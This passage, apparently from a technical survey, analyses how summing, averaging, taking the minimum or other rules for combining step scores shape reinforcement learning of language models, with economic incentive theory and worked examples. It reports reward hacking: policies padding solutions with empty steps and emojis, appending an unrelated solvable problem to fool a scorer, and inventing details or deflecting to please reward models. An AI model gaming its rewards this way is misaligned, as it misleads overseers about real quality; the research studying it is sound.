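| p | Rule | Combined score | Marginal reward of the 0.30 step | Marginal reward of a 0.95 step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ | Minimum | 0.30 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.09 |
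| 0 | Geometric mean | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | Quadratic mean | 0.84 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| ∞ | Maximum | 0.95 | 0 | 1 |

The sum is n times the arithmetic mean, so each step has a marginal reward of 1. The product is outside the family, and each step's marginal reward is the product of all the other scores. In this example, the step that scored 0.30 has a marginal reward of 0.73. If all five steps scored 0.5, each would have a marginal reward of only 0.06, compared with 0.20 under the geometric mean.

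At p = 0 the formula becomes M₀/(n × sᵢ). *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) derives the same expression for a reward equal to the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gives to the tokens of a reference answer. Because training acts on the logarithm of each token's probability, the paper then multiplies the expression by that probability, which gives the same result for every token. So the geometric mean favours weak steps if raising a score by 0.01 takes the same effort for every step, but all steps gain equally if raising a score by 1% of itself takes the same effort.

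Power means are already used to train language models. *One Ring to Rule Them All* (2026) applies them to the ratios between a token's new and old probabilities, and setting p = 1 gives a version of GRPO. This changes how an update treats the tokens of an attempt, whereas the rules compared here change the reward.

### Whether training follows marginal reward

The formula gives the gain a policy would get from a better step, but experiments are needed to find out whether training then improves that step. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that varied the reward model instead of the aggregation rule.

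In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small policies against two reward models, one built on Qwen and the other on Llama. Neither reward model could tell true statements from false ones, but they rewarded different styles. When the team asked about 300 studies, towns, companies and other things that do not exist, the Qwen reward model scored invented details higher than honest uncertainty. The Llama reward model gave invented details no such advantage in the Qwen policy's initial outputs, and it scored deflection higher once that policy had trained against it.

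The policies changed accordingly. Before training, they invented details in 83% and 95% of cases. Training against the Qwen reward model raised the rate to between 97% and 100%, while training against the Llama reward model lowered it to 17% and 30%. The policies trained against the Llama model had learned to deflect, and they left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered.

In the same experiment, one fault, adopting a wrong answer suggested by the user, had little effect on the score from either reward model. The policies' tendency to adopt such answers stayed within 0.09 of its starting level, whereas training increased the faults that raised the reward.

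Neglect therefore means something different for a language model than for a person. A person who gains nothing by contributing gives nothing, but a model starts with the skill it gained in earlier training. If improving a step earns no extra reward, the model's skill at that step will probably stay about the same, unless improving the other steps uses up something the neglected step needs. This more damaging kind of neglect happened with the video-editing model, whose tool calls used up the budget it needed to finish.

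### A worked example with three steps

Suppose a policy writes three steps, each scored between 0 and 1. Reaching a score of s takes s²/2 units of effort on each of the first two steps and 2s², four times as much, on the third. The reward is three times the combined score the rule gives, and the policy settles on the step scores that maximize reward minus total effort.

Under the mean, the reward is s₁ + s₂ + s₃, so each step has a marginal reward of 1. The marginal cost is s for an easy step and 4s for the hard one, so the best plan gives the easy steps a score of 1 and the hard step 0.25. Under the minimum, raising a score above the lowest adds no reward, so the best plan gives all three steps the same score m. Reward minus cost is then 3m − 3m², which is highest at m = 0.5.

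| Rule | Easy steps | Hard step | Reward minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 and 1 | 0.75 | 6.13 |
| Mean | 1 and 1 | 0.25 | 1.13 |
| Geometric mean | 0.79 and 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| Minimum | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Maximum | 1 and 0 | 0 | 2.50 |
| Product | 1 and 1 | 0.75 | 0.13 |

Compared with the mean, the minimum doubles the hard step's score and halves the easy steps' scores. Whether that is an improvement depends on the task. In a proof that one wrong line would ruin, three steps at 0.5 may be better than two at 1 and one at 0.25. But if the scores are independent chances of being right, the whole chain is right 12.5% of the time under the minimum and 25% of the time under the mean. The minimum equalises the scores, which doesn't necessarily make the chain as reliable as possible with the same resources.

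Training with the maximum leaves the policy with one good step. The maximum also has a worse local optimum, where only the hard step is good, with a score of 0.75. From there, a small improvement to an easy step brings a penalty without raising the reward, so a policy that improves gradually would not find the better solution.

Under the product rule, training can settle with all three scores at zero. When the scores are all small, their product is far smaller, so a slight improvement adds less benefit than cost. Whether the policy falls to zero or reaches the solution in the table depends on where it starts, and the boundary passes through scores of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. If the policy starts at 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, all three scores fall to zero, because lowering each one reduces the cost by more than the benefit. If it starts at 0.7, 0.7 and 0.35, every score is worth raising, and the policy reaches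 the solution in the table. The geometric mean avoids this problem because raising all three scores together from near zero adds more benefit than cost.

These numbers depend on the size of the reward. If the multiplier is k instead of 3, the hard step reaches k/4 under the sum, k/12 under the mean and k/6 under the minimum, each capped at 1. Once k is at least 12, all three rules produce perfect scores, so the choice among them no longer matters. The sum behaves like the mean with a multiplier three times as large, so the gap between their rows in the table comes from scale alone. A larger k shrinks the product's trap but never removes it. Under the maximum, the hard step stays at 0 for every k.

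In real training, k corresponds roughly to the size of the reward relative to the penalty for drift. GRPO cancels the scale of the rewards, so the strength of the drift penalty plays the role of k. The penalty limits how far a policy drifts. Wang and colleagues used two stronger reward models to measure true quality. In a single run with a loose penalty, quality ended 0.067 standard deviations below its peak, while with two tighter penalties it fell by at most 0.007.

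### One policy has no rival interests

Ann gives too little because Ben gets half the benefit of every unit she buys. In a proof, a single policy writes every line and receives the entire reward, so there is no second contributor to share the benefit. It is therefore fair to object that free riding, in the economists' sense, cannot happen among the steps of one policy.

The objection is right about free riding. Cornes and Hartley found that people facing a slightly smoothed minimum settle well below the level that would be best for all of them, but a single policy does not. In the three-step example, the harmonic mean gives scores of about 0.70, 0.70 and 0.44, and as p falls further the scores approach 0.5 each, which is the best plan under the strict minimum. A policy is more like the planner in Varian's paper, who chooses everyone's effort to maximise total benefit minus total cost. Even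 this planner accepts a less reliable system under the minimum than under the sum, because each increase in the minimum requires more effort from everybody.

The objection does not rule out neglect, which requires only that the marginal reward be below the marginal cost. Under the maximum, the policy in the example abandons the hard step because doing so is part of the best plan for total reward. Common interests would prevent free riding, but they would not prevent this neglect.

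Coordination failure is more complicated. Suppose all three steps score 0.3 under the minimum. Raising only one of them gains nothing, and this is what trapped the students in van Huyck and colleagues' experiments. A policy doesn't depend on other people's choices, however, and can improve all its steps in one update. Random variation between attempts also helps. If the scores vary a little and independently, each step is sometimes the lowest, and raising its average score raises the average minimum in proportion to how often that happens. In the example, rewards and costs balance near 0.5 when the hard step is the lowest in two thirds of attempts and each easy step in one sixth. A policy trained on samples should therefore move out of the low equilibria, though perhaps slowly, because each attempt carries information about only one of its steps. It will stay stuck if one step is almost always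 the lowest and never varies, since the other steps then receive no signal.

Credit assignment can also bring back the problem of separate interests. If a training algorithm reinforces each step only according to that step's own score, it gives the second step no credit for making the third easier. Including later scores in each step's return avoids this.

### One worker with several tasks

Economists have a separate theory of how one person divides effort among several tasks, and it fits a trained policy better than the theory of public goods. Its starting point is the work of Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. An employer, the principal, pays a worker, the agent, a fixed wage plus a rate αᵢ for measured performance on each task i. The agent chooses efforts t at a personal cost C(t), and wherever effort is positive it satisfies

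αᵢ = ∂C/∂tᵢ

This condition, that marginal pay equals marginal cost, also produced the unconstrained scores in the three-step example.

Pay in this model affects both how hard people work and how they divide their attention among their duties. Holmstrom and Milgrom's main illustration is the proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills in the tests. In the model, rewarding the tested skills reduces the other teaching if the two compete for a teacher's effort, but promotes both if doing more of one makes the other easier.

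In one version of the model, the best bonus is zero. A homeowner can measure a contractor's punctuality but not their care, and the job is worthless without care. If the homeowner offers any bonus for punctuality, the contractor will put no effort into care, so the homeowner should pay a fixed wage. This works because the contractor is willing to do a certain amount of work without a bonus and will divide it as the homeowner asks.

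A language model's existing skill plays a similar role. If a verifier cannot score some essential step, rewarding only the steps it can score may be worse than giving no step rewards. In the economic model, another way to encourage a task is to pay less for the tasks that compete with it. Taking the minimum of the step scores has this effect automatically, because improving an easy step adds no reward once its score is above the lowest.

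Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this theory to trained AI systems. They assume that a system has finite resources, responds to its evaluation, and behaves as if it were maximising a mixture of the reward and the designer's true goal. They prove that such a system puts too little effort into any aspect of quality that the evaluation does not cover. It may abandon such an aspect entirely unless the first bit of effort there is extremely productive. For rewards that are not simple weighted sums, they replace each weight with a local derivative, which is the marginal reward in the formula above, so a step that the rule ignores is treated the same as a step that nobody scored.

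They take the response to reward as an axiom, so their proof cannot count as evidence for it. They suggest testing a system by varying its token budget and reward weights and checking whether its choices are consistent with maximising any single objective. The local derivative also does not exist where it would be most useful. Under the minimum, the best plan makes all the scores equal, and at that point lowering one score reduces the reward while raising it alone adds nothing.

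How strongly will a policy favour its easier steps? In a model by Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, even a tiny difference in cost is enough. The agent has two tasks and knows which is cheaper, but the principal does not. The principal's benefit is

(δ × smaller effort + larger effort) ÷ (δ + 1)

so a large δ makes it close to the minimum and δ = 1 makes it the mean. The agent's cost depends on a weighted total of the two efforts. If both tasks pay the same rate, the agent puts all the effort into the cheaper one. The three-step example is milder because there each step becomes more costly to improve as its score rises, regardless of the others.

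Ederer and colleagues propose a remedy, which is to hide the weights from the agent. The principal commits to a coin toss that decides which task earns the higher rate, and the agent must choose how much effort to put into each task before the toss. An agent who dislikes risk spreads effort across both tasks as insurance, but one who cares only about average pay still specialises.

The basic policy gradient maximises average reward, so it corresponds to the second kind of agent. Rewarding one randomly chosen step gives the same average reward as rewarding the mean of all the step scores, and it should produce the same neglect with more noise. Choosing the step at random reduces this neglect only if the reward is also a curved function of the score. For example, if the reward is the square root of the chosen score, its average ranks attempts of equal length exactly as the power mean with p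 = 1/2 does. Risk aversion and a value of p below 1 therefore describe the same preference for balance.

*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) tested a curve of this kind in a training experiment. The experiment combined two scores for a whole response, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Simple addition lets a high score on one make up for a dangerously low score on the other, so the researchers doubled the penalty for harmlessness scores below a threshold and took a logarithm above it, which made further gains count for less. A larger model then compared the resulting model's responses with those of a model trained using ordinary addition. Excluding ties, it preferred the new model's responses in 75% of comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness.

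Marginal reward at the start of training evidently does not determine everything a policy learns. In one variant, the team removed the doubled penalty but kept the logarithm. This lowered the marginal reward for harmlessness, which should have shifted the policy toward helpfulness. Instead, helpfulness dropped severely because the policy often avoided answering.

MacDonald and Marx (2001), in *Adverse Specialization*, study activities that compete for the agent's effort although the principal needs them together. The best pay scheme makes the agent treat the activities as complements and gives large rewards only for success on several of them. The scheme is often not monotone, so better performance can sometimes lower pay. Among the rules for combining step scores, the minimum and the product come closest to this scheme, which suits tasks such as proofs, where the steps are needed together.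 In a search where one good idea is enough, the designer's benefit resembles the maximum of the step scores, and neglecting the other steps may do no harm.

### What each rule should encourage

Padding, omission and merging change the number of steps, so recomputing the combined score shows their effects. The five-step attempt is again the example.

Adding a trivial step that scores 0.95 raises the sum from 4.00 to 4.95 and the mean from 0.80 to about 0.83, lowers the product slightly, and leaves the minimum unchanged. Leaving out the 0.30 step instead lowers the sum to 3.70 but raises the mean to 0.93, the product from 0.22 to 0.73, and the minimum from 0.30 to 0.90. These increases are appropriate if the step was a needless mistake. If the step was necessary but difficult, they reward the policy for hiding the difficulty, unless the verifier gives a later step a lower score because of the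 gap.

The effect of merging steps depends on how the verifier scores the combined step. Suppose the policy joins the 0.30 step to the 0.90 step after it and the result scores 0.60. The sum falls to 3.40, while the mean rises to 0.85, the product to 0.49 and the minimum to 0.60. A stricter verifier might give the combined step 0.30. The minimum would then stay at 0.30 and the mean would fall to 0.78, but the product would still rise slightly because it has one fewer factor below 1.

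Random errors in the scores also bias training towards shorter or longer attempts, depending on the combining rule. If each step has an independent 10% chance of an undeserved low score, 41% of five-step attempts contain at least one, and 88% of twenty-step attempts do. The minimum therefore favours short attempts even when every step is sound. Under the maximum, undeserved high scores favour long attempts, because each extra step is another chance to get one.

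The predictions below assume correctness scores between 0 and 1. If bad steps get negative scores, the sum also rewards leaving them out. If each score is instead a forecast of success, the last score can reflect the quality of the whole attempt, which weakens the predictions of neglect and stalled learning in the last score's row.

| Rule | Padding | Omission | Merging | Neglect of hard steps | Stalled learning |
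|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Strong, since any positive score adds reward | Discouraged | Discouraged; splitting steps gains reward | Likely when hard steps cost more to improve | Unlikely |
| Mean | Moderate, with steps that score above the average | Likely for steps below the average | Likely for weak steps if the verifier is lenient | Likely, as under the sum | Unlikely, though each step's share shrinks in long attempts |
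| Geometric mean | Moderate, with steps above the geometric mean | Likely, especially for very low scores | Likely for weak steps if the verifier is lenient | Milder than under the mean | Possible for the other steps when one score is near zero |
| Product | Discouraged | Strong for any step below 1 | Strong, even with a fairly strict verifier | Mild once the other scores are high | Strong when several scores are low |
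| Minimum | No gain, and a risk of a new lowest score | Strong for the worst step | Likely for the worst step if the verifier is lenient | Least; easy steps stop improving instead | Likely when the worst step cannot improve |
| Maximum | Likely, as extra chances of one high score | No penalty if the best step remains | Little effect | Strong for every step but the best | Likely for every step but the best |
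| Last score | Likely, as an easy final step | No direct penalty before the final step | Little effect before the final step | Strong for earlier steps | Likely for earlier steps |

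## Adding or averaging step scores

Adding and averaging differ mainly in how they treat the number of steps. Adding should encourage any padding that earns a positive score, while averaging should encourage only padding that scores above the current average.

### What a filler step earns

Suppose the policy adds five filler steps, such as restatements of the question, to the attempt with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.95. If each filler step scores 0.95, the sum rises from 4.00 to 8.75 and the mean from 0.80 to 0.875, even though the faulty third step still scores 0.30.

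Repairing that step so that it scores 0.90 would add 0.60 to the sum, less than the 0.95 that one filler step adds. The repair would add 0.12 to the mean, and the policy would need twenty filler steps to raise the mean as much. Filler steps can raise the sum without limit, but they can never raise the mean above their own score.

When step scores are summed, the zero point of the scale affects what the policy learns. If the designer subtracts a constant c from every score, each extra step adds its score minus c to the total. With c = 0.92, each filler step adds only 0.03. With c = 1, every imperfect step lowers the total, so the policy does best by writing as few of them as it can. When scores are averaged, subtracting c lowers every attempt's mean by c, so their ranking doesn't change. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives one version of this shift, in which a step's reward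 is the logarithm of the probability that it is correct. That logarithm is never above zero, so an extra step can't raise the total.

### Padding in trained models

Padding appeared in an early test of step scores as training rewards. In October 2024, Gao, Xu and colleagues, in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics problems. The policy earned 5 for a correct final answer plus the PRM's score for every step, so a correct answer was worth little more than five steps that the PRM scored highly.

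The number of steps and the length of the solutions both rose sharply during training. In one example, a question about the tenth term of a sequence, the policy wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which scored 0.98 and 0.93 despite containing no mathematics. It then added steps containing only a single word or an emoji. The PRM mistakenly gave high scores to the empty steps near the start, but it scored the later ones at only 0.12 to 0.20. Those still increased the reward because the scores were positive and were summed, and the total reached 146.42.

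Accuracy on the MATH test set fell from 24.9% to 11.2% after one epoch of training (a pass through the training problems), and fell further in later epochs. Training on the final answer alone raised accuracy to 30.6%.

The PRM's labels came from Monte Carlo completions, so its scores were closer to forecasts of success than to judgments of correctness. Summing is an especially odd choice here because it counts the same eventual success again at every step. According to Cheng and colleagues, whose training collapsed when they used the sum, another problem is that the range of possible returns grows with the number of steps.

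Gao and colleagues also padded correct solutions by hand, appending lines such as "Step done", repeating a middle step, or repeating the final sentence. Summed scores were much higher for solutions with added lines or a repeated middle step than for the originals. Dividing the sum by the number of steps only partly solved the problem, because a solution that repeated its final sentence often enough still scored higher than the original. Repeating a sentence that scores above the solution's average raises the mean.

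### Clipping and taking differences

Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies, which they call Clip and Delta. Clip chooses a threshold η and replaces each step score r with

min(r − η, 0)

With η = 0.90, the five scores in the example become 0, 0, −0.60, 0 and 0. A filler step that scores 0.95 now adds nothing to the total, and an emoji that scores 0.20 lowers it by 0.70. The policy can raise its total only by having fewer or milder bad steps. One way is to leave out the third step, which raises the total from −0.60 to 0, so Clip relies on the reward for a correct answer to discourage omission.

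Delta subtracts the next step's score from each step's score, except for the last two steps. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets zero because the reward for the final answer already guides it.

| Step | Score | Delta reward | Total from this step onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 − 0.90 = −0.60 | 0.30 |
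| 4 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

The rewards telescope, so every score after the first cancels out of the total. The second step's 0.90, for example, is added in its own reward and subtracted in the first step's. The total is therefore the first step's score, 0.95, no matter how many filler steps the policy adds after it.

The scores still influence training. As the right-hand column shows, the return of every step except the last is its own score, to which the algorithm adds the reward for the final answer. At any point, a step that scores 0.95 therefore gains more probability than one that scores 0.60, even if the first is filler. But filler no longer increases the returns of earlier steps, as it does under the sum.

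The table gives accuracy on MATH when the policy writes its most probable answer. Every trained version also received the reward for a correct final answer.

| Step reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 24.90% |
| None | 30.58% |
| Raw scores, after one epoch | 11.16% |
| Normalised scores, after two epochs | 29.66% |
| Normalised scores, after five epochs | 12.36% |
| Clip | 30.30% |
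| Delta | 30.68% |
| Clip, then Delta | 31.44% |

The remedies clearly prevented the damage, but the evidence that step scores then helped is weaker. On MATH, the combined version scored higher than answer-only training for five of the six models compared, by less than one percentage point each time, and 0.42 points lower for the sixth.

### Reward shaping

Padding is much older than language models. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a robot footballer that earns rewards for scoring goals and for getting the ball. The robot may learn to vibrate against the ball, touching it repeatedly, and never try to score. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes more generally that repeated bonuses can favour longer attempts or delay the end of a task. A bonus that the agent can collect only once does not accumulate, but it can still change which attempts the agent prefers.

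The standard solution is potential-based reward shaping, due to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount on later rewards, taken as 1 here. A robot that approaches the ball gains some potential and loses the same amount when it backs away, so going back and forth earns nothing. Ng and colleagues proved that adding such rewards never changes which policy is best. They also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the task.

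For a language model, the state is the prompt and the steps written so far, and a success-forecast score is a natural potential. If the five scores in the example are forecasts, and the forecast before the first step was 0.60, the first four steps earn +0.35, −0.05, −0.60 and +0.60. In tasks that end, the final state must have a potential of zero, a condition that *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) takes from earlier work by Grześ. The last step therefore earns 0 − 0.90 = −0.90, and the total is −0.60.

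That total is the negative of the starting forecast, which the policy cannot influence, so every attempt at this prompt gets −0.60, however long it is. Without the condition, the total would be 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35, and the policy could increase it with any ending that the scorer rated highly.

If every attempt gets the same total, the shaping rewards can help only by changing which steps receive credit. The return from a given step onwards becomes the outcome reward minus the forecast just before that step, so the forecast acts as a baseline that changes from step to step. If the attempt succeeds and earns 1, the returns of the five steps are 0.40, 0.05, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.10. The fourth step, which rescued an attempt that had seemed likely to fail, gets the largest return.

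Delta also uses differences between neighbouring scores, but it compares each step's score with the next step's instead of the previous one's. This leaves the step's own score in its return, so the 1999 guarantee does not cover Delta.

Other recent methods also depart from the theorem. *TACO* (2026), a method for training models to use tools, adds differences of this form but applies them to whole attempts under GRPO's normalisation, with only an approximate potential. The paper therefore uses the theorem to argue that the method is sound, but claims no guarantee for the full procedure. *SHAPE* (2026) deliberately gives up exact invariance. Its discount depends on the length of each reasoning segment. With a discount of 0.9, a filler segment that leaves the forecast at 0.95 earns 0.9 × 0.95 − 0.95, or about −0.10. The paper proves that correct solutions still earn more than incorrect ones,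 whatever their length.

### Four rewards from one scorer

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) give the fullest comparison of ways to add or average step scores. Their scorer writes out its reasoning about each step, marks the step correct or incorrect, and then judges whether the final answer is right. They trained it without known answers by having a larger model check each of about 64,000 solutions sixteen times and labelling each step by majority vote.

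The policy was Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The team first trained it on 113,000 worked solutions to put tags around its steps, then ran GRPO on 17,000 problems with sixteen attempts at each. They tried four rewards. In the formulas below, y is 1 if the scorer's final verdict is yes and 0 if no, n is the number of steps, and k is the number of steps the scorer marked correct.

- **Process-aware:** the reward is y. The step marks matter only through their influence on the verdict.
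- **Step-augmented:** the reward is 0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × y.
- **Selective advantage:** each attempt gets its GRPO advantage from y. The program then sets that advantage to zero on correct steps of attempts with a negative advantage and on incorrect steps of the others.
- **Global step-reward:** each step earns +1/n if correct and −1/n if incorrect. The step-score version of GRPO turns these rewards into an advantage for each step. This has a weight of 0.2, and the advantage from y has a weight of 0.8.

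In the first two, an answer in the wrong format earns nothing. The table shows average accuracy on MATH-500 and the 2024 and 2025 exams of AIME, an American math competition.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Selective advantage | 44.0% |
| Global step-reward | 41.19% |
| Process-aware | 41.13% |
| Step-augmented | lowest of the four |
| Known correct answers, no scorer | 38% |

Using only the verdict worked about as well as global step-reward, which is much more complicated. Selective advantage's lead is hard to interpret. Each AIME paper has 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the three-test average by 1.1 points. Elsewhere, Rahman and colleagues report process-aware results that average 45.1% on the same three tests, so scores seem to vary between measurements by more than the gap between the formulas.

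The choice of scorer mattered more than the choice among the top three formulas. With the process-aware reward, a scorer that marked the steps without writing out its reasoning led to only 34.0%, although it was slightly better at finding the first error on ProcessBench (67.5 against 65.7).

### Longer solutions from one average, shorter from another

The step-augmented reward led to step inflation. One problem is to find the sum of all number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. The policy solved it correctly in 19 steps at training step 80 and in 39 steps at training step 270. The later solution uses nine steps to rewrite the two numbers in base 10, up from two.

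Averaging lets easy steps dilute errors. If the scorer marks one step wrong, the share of correct steps is 18/19 (0.947) in the short version and 38/39 (0.974) in the long one. This share makes up 40% of the reward, so the long version's reward is only 0.011 higher. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose four attempts, three with 19 steps and one with 39, have the same verdict and one wrong step each. The long attempt then has an advantage of +1.73, the same as a lone correct attempt among four.

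Without a penalty related to the number of steps, global step-reward led the policy to put its entire solution inside a single pair of step tags. The formula comes from *RL Tango* (2025), where dividing by n was meant to remove any bias towards longer or shorter solutions.

Rahman and colleagues blame that division, because a single correct step earns 1/1 while each of several earns less. This can't be the whole explanation, since five correct steps earn 1/5 each and that also adds up to 1. GRPO breaks the tie by subtracting the group's average from every step reward before adding them up. If μ is the average of all step rewards in the group and σ their standard deviation, the advantage at the first step of an attempt is

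(average mark − n × μ) ÷ σ

where each mark is +1 or −1. Every extra step costs μ/σ. Suppose a group has two attempts, one with a single step and one with five, and the scorer marks every step correct. Then μ is 1/3, and the first-step advantages are +2.24 for the short attempt and −2.24 for the long one, so training makes a flawless five-step solution less likely. If the scorer marked most steps wrong, μ would be negative and extra steps would pay instead.

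The next table puts three attempts in one group to compare the two formulas.

| Attempt | Share of correct steps | Step-augmented bonus | Global step advantage at the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps, one wrong | 0.80 | 0.32 | −0.6 |
| 10 steps, one wrong | 0.90 | 0.36 | −2.9 |
| 1 step, correct | 1.00 | 0.40 | +3.5 |

Both formulas rank the one-step attempt highest, but a policy that normally writes about twenty steps will rarely produce a one-step solution to learn from. Among the lengths it does produce, the step-augmented bonus favours longer attempts and global step-reward favours shorter ones, which is probably why training went in opposite directions. The scorer then rarely penalised the one-step format. It still tried to split the single block into parts, but only the first part's mark counted, and it usually marked that part correct.

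Selective advantage doesn't average the marks, but without a penalty it also led to solutions with more and more steps. As solutions grew longer, the scorer marked few steps as wrong. In a failed attempt, only the steps marked wrong lose probability, and GRPO divides their effect by the length of the attempt, so a long failed attempt with one step marked wrong is barely punished.

The process-aware reward also led to a form of padding. When the team did not enforce the answer format, the policy learned to attempt the given problem and then append an unrelated one that it could solve. The scorer gave these responses full marks, while real accuracy fell almost to zero. Switching between a sum and a mean would not have helped, because the scorer's verdict was wrong.

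### Averaging while the scorer learns

The rule for combining scores can also affect the scorer's training. *rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, February 2026) used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of good behaviour, in this case solutions written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Training alternated between the scorer and the policy. The scorer learned to score these solutions above the policy's failed attempts, and the policy learned from the scores and from the correctness of its answers.

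The scorer gives a score to every token. To reduce reward hacking, Wu and colleagues used the average of these scores instead of their total in the scorer's training loss. A plausible reason is that the total would let the scorer tell the two kinds of solution apart by length alone. If the examples were longer, for instance, a small positive score on every token would be enough to give them a higher total. Wu and colleagues did not test the average against the total, so their results can't show how much this choice mattered. They also made this choice for the scorer's loss, so it provides little evidence about whether averaging would help in the policy's own update.

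The method as a whole did somewhat better than training on final answers alone with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each attempt with the average of the others. Using the most probable answer to each problem, a policy based on Qwen3-4B scored 41.6% across five mathematics tests, compared with 38.4% for RLOO. With sixteen sampled answers per problem, the scores were closer, at 38.5% and 37.3%.

### Why designers still add scores

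The first advantage of adding is a dense signal, because every step's score counts in every attempt. Wu and colleagues trained a policy only on problems it could not solve at the start. With a reward for correct answers alone, accuracy stayed low for a long time because there were almost no correct answers to reinforce. With their scorer, accuracy began to improve early and ended higher.

A sum or mean also gives partial credit. An attempt with four sound steps out of five earns more than one with none, even if both end in a wrong answer. This is appropriate when each part has value on its own. For example, the cleaning robot's owner benefits from each clean room, and an essay rubric may give points for separate qualities. Partial credit is less suitable for a proof, where one false line leaves the result unproven even if the other four are sound.

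Random errors also do less harm under addition. If a scorer is right on average, the sum and the mean are too, whereas the same errors bias the minimum and the maximum.

The last advantage is that standard algorithms add scores by default, so a designer who adds step scores can use existing programs unchanged. The shaping theorem also assumes that rewards are summed.

It is less certain whether these advantages lead to better models. *RL Tango* reports that adding its step rewards to outcome rewards improved accuracy on five competition tests by an average of 25.5% in relative terms. But its verifier kept learning alongside the policy, which may have contributed as much to the gain as the step rewards did. When Wu and colleagues ran the same method on two other models, it did slightly worse in mathematics than training on final answers alone (30.2% against 31.7%, and 37.8% against 38.4%).

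One compromise is to add step scores early in training and then phase them out, as the video-editing experiment in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* did. The model then averaged 0.568 on the first three types of task, barely above the 0.559 it reached with outcome rewards alone. But it reasoned at more length and reflected on its work more often than when the weight on step scores stayed fixed.

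## Rewarding the worst step

Padding an attempt with extra steps can't raise a reward that depends only on the lowest step score. Researchers have used this minimum rule in two ways. One gives the whole attempt a single reward equal to its lowest step score, and the other uses the lowest score to give each step its own return.

### One reward or a return for each step

*Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (Fan, Pu and colleagues, 2026) takes the first approach in a method called PROSE. It samples a group of attempts at each question, gives each attempt its lowest step score as a reward, and passes the rewards to GRPO. All tokens in an attempt then share one advantage, as they do when the reward depends only on the final answer.

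PURE, the method that Cheng and colleagues published in April 2025, takes the second. Its objective is also the expected value of the lowest score, but it divides the credit among the steps. Cheng and colleagues reason that the worst step alone fixes the value of the attempt, that the steps before it led the model to write it, and that the steps after it contribute nothing. If the scores are r₁ to rₙ and step w has the lowest, the return of step t is

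G = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

For the attempt with step scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.95, PROSE gives every step a reward of 0.30. PURE's returns for the five steps are 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0 and 0.

In the blog post that introduced PURE, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave two reasons for choosing the minimum over the product, the other common rule for selection. The product can't handle negative scores, and it shrinks towards zero when an attempt has many steps.

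### What the steps after the worst one receive

A return of zero can be good or bad, depending on the scale of the scores. PURE's scorer gives negative numbers to steps that look wrong. On a scale from −1 to 1, the five scores would be 0.90, 0.80, −0.40, 0.80 and 0.90, and the returns would be −0.40 for the first three steps and 0 for the last two. The sound steps at the end would then get a higher return than the faulty one, as they should.

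If the lowest score is positive, as when the scorer finds no error, the steps after the lowest-scoring one get a return of zero, the worst in the attempt, however good they are. A step can therefore get a higher return by scoring lower than every step before it. Suppose the lowest score so far is 0.60 and one step remains. If that step scores 0.90, its return is 0. If it scores 0.50, it becomes the lowest-scoring step and its return is 0.50, so training reinforces the weaker ending more. PURE's baseline doesn't correct this, because it subtracts the same number in both cases.

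*Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) offers a possible repair. It describes how to turn problems whose objective isn't a sum, including maximising the expected minimum, into ordinary ones with summed rewards. The method adds information about past rewards to the state, because the best next action can depend on it. A risky step can lower the minimum only a little if the lowest score is already 0.20, but it may lower it a lot if every score so far is above 0.90. Standard results such as the policy gradient theorem apply to the converted problem.

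Rewarding the minimum requires tracking only the lowest score so far. The first step earns its own score, and each later step earns the change it makes to that lowest score. These rewards add up to the final minimum.

| Step | Score | PROSE's reward | PURE's return | Reward from the running minimum | Return from the running minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
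| 2 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.05 | −0.65 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

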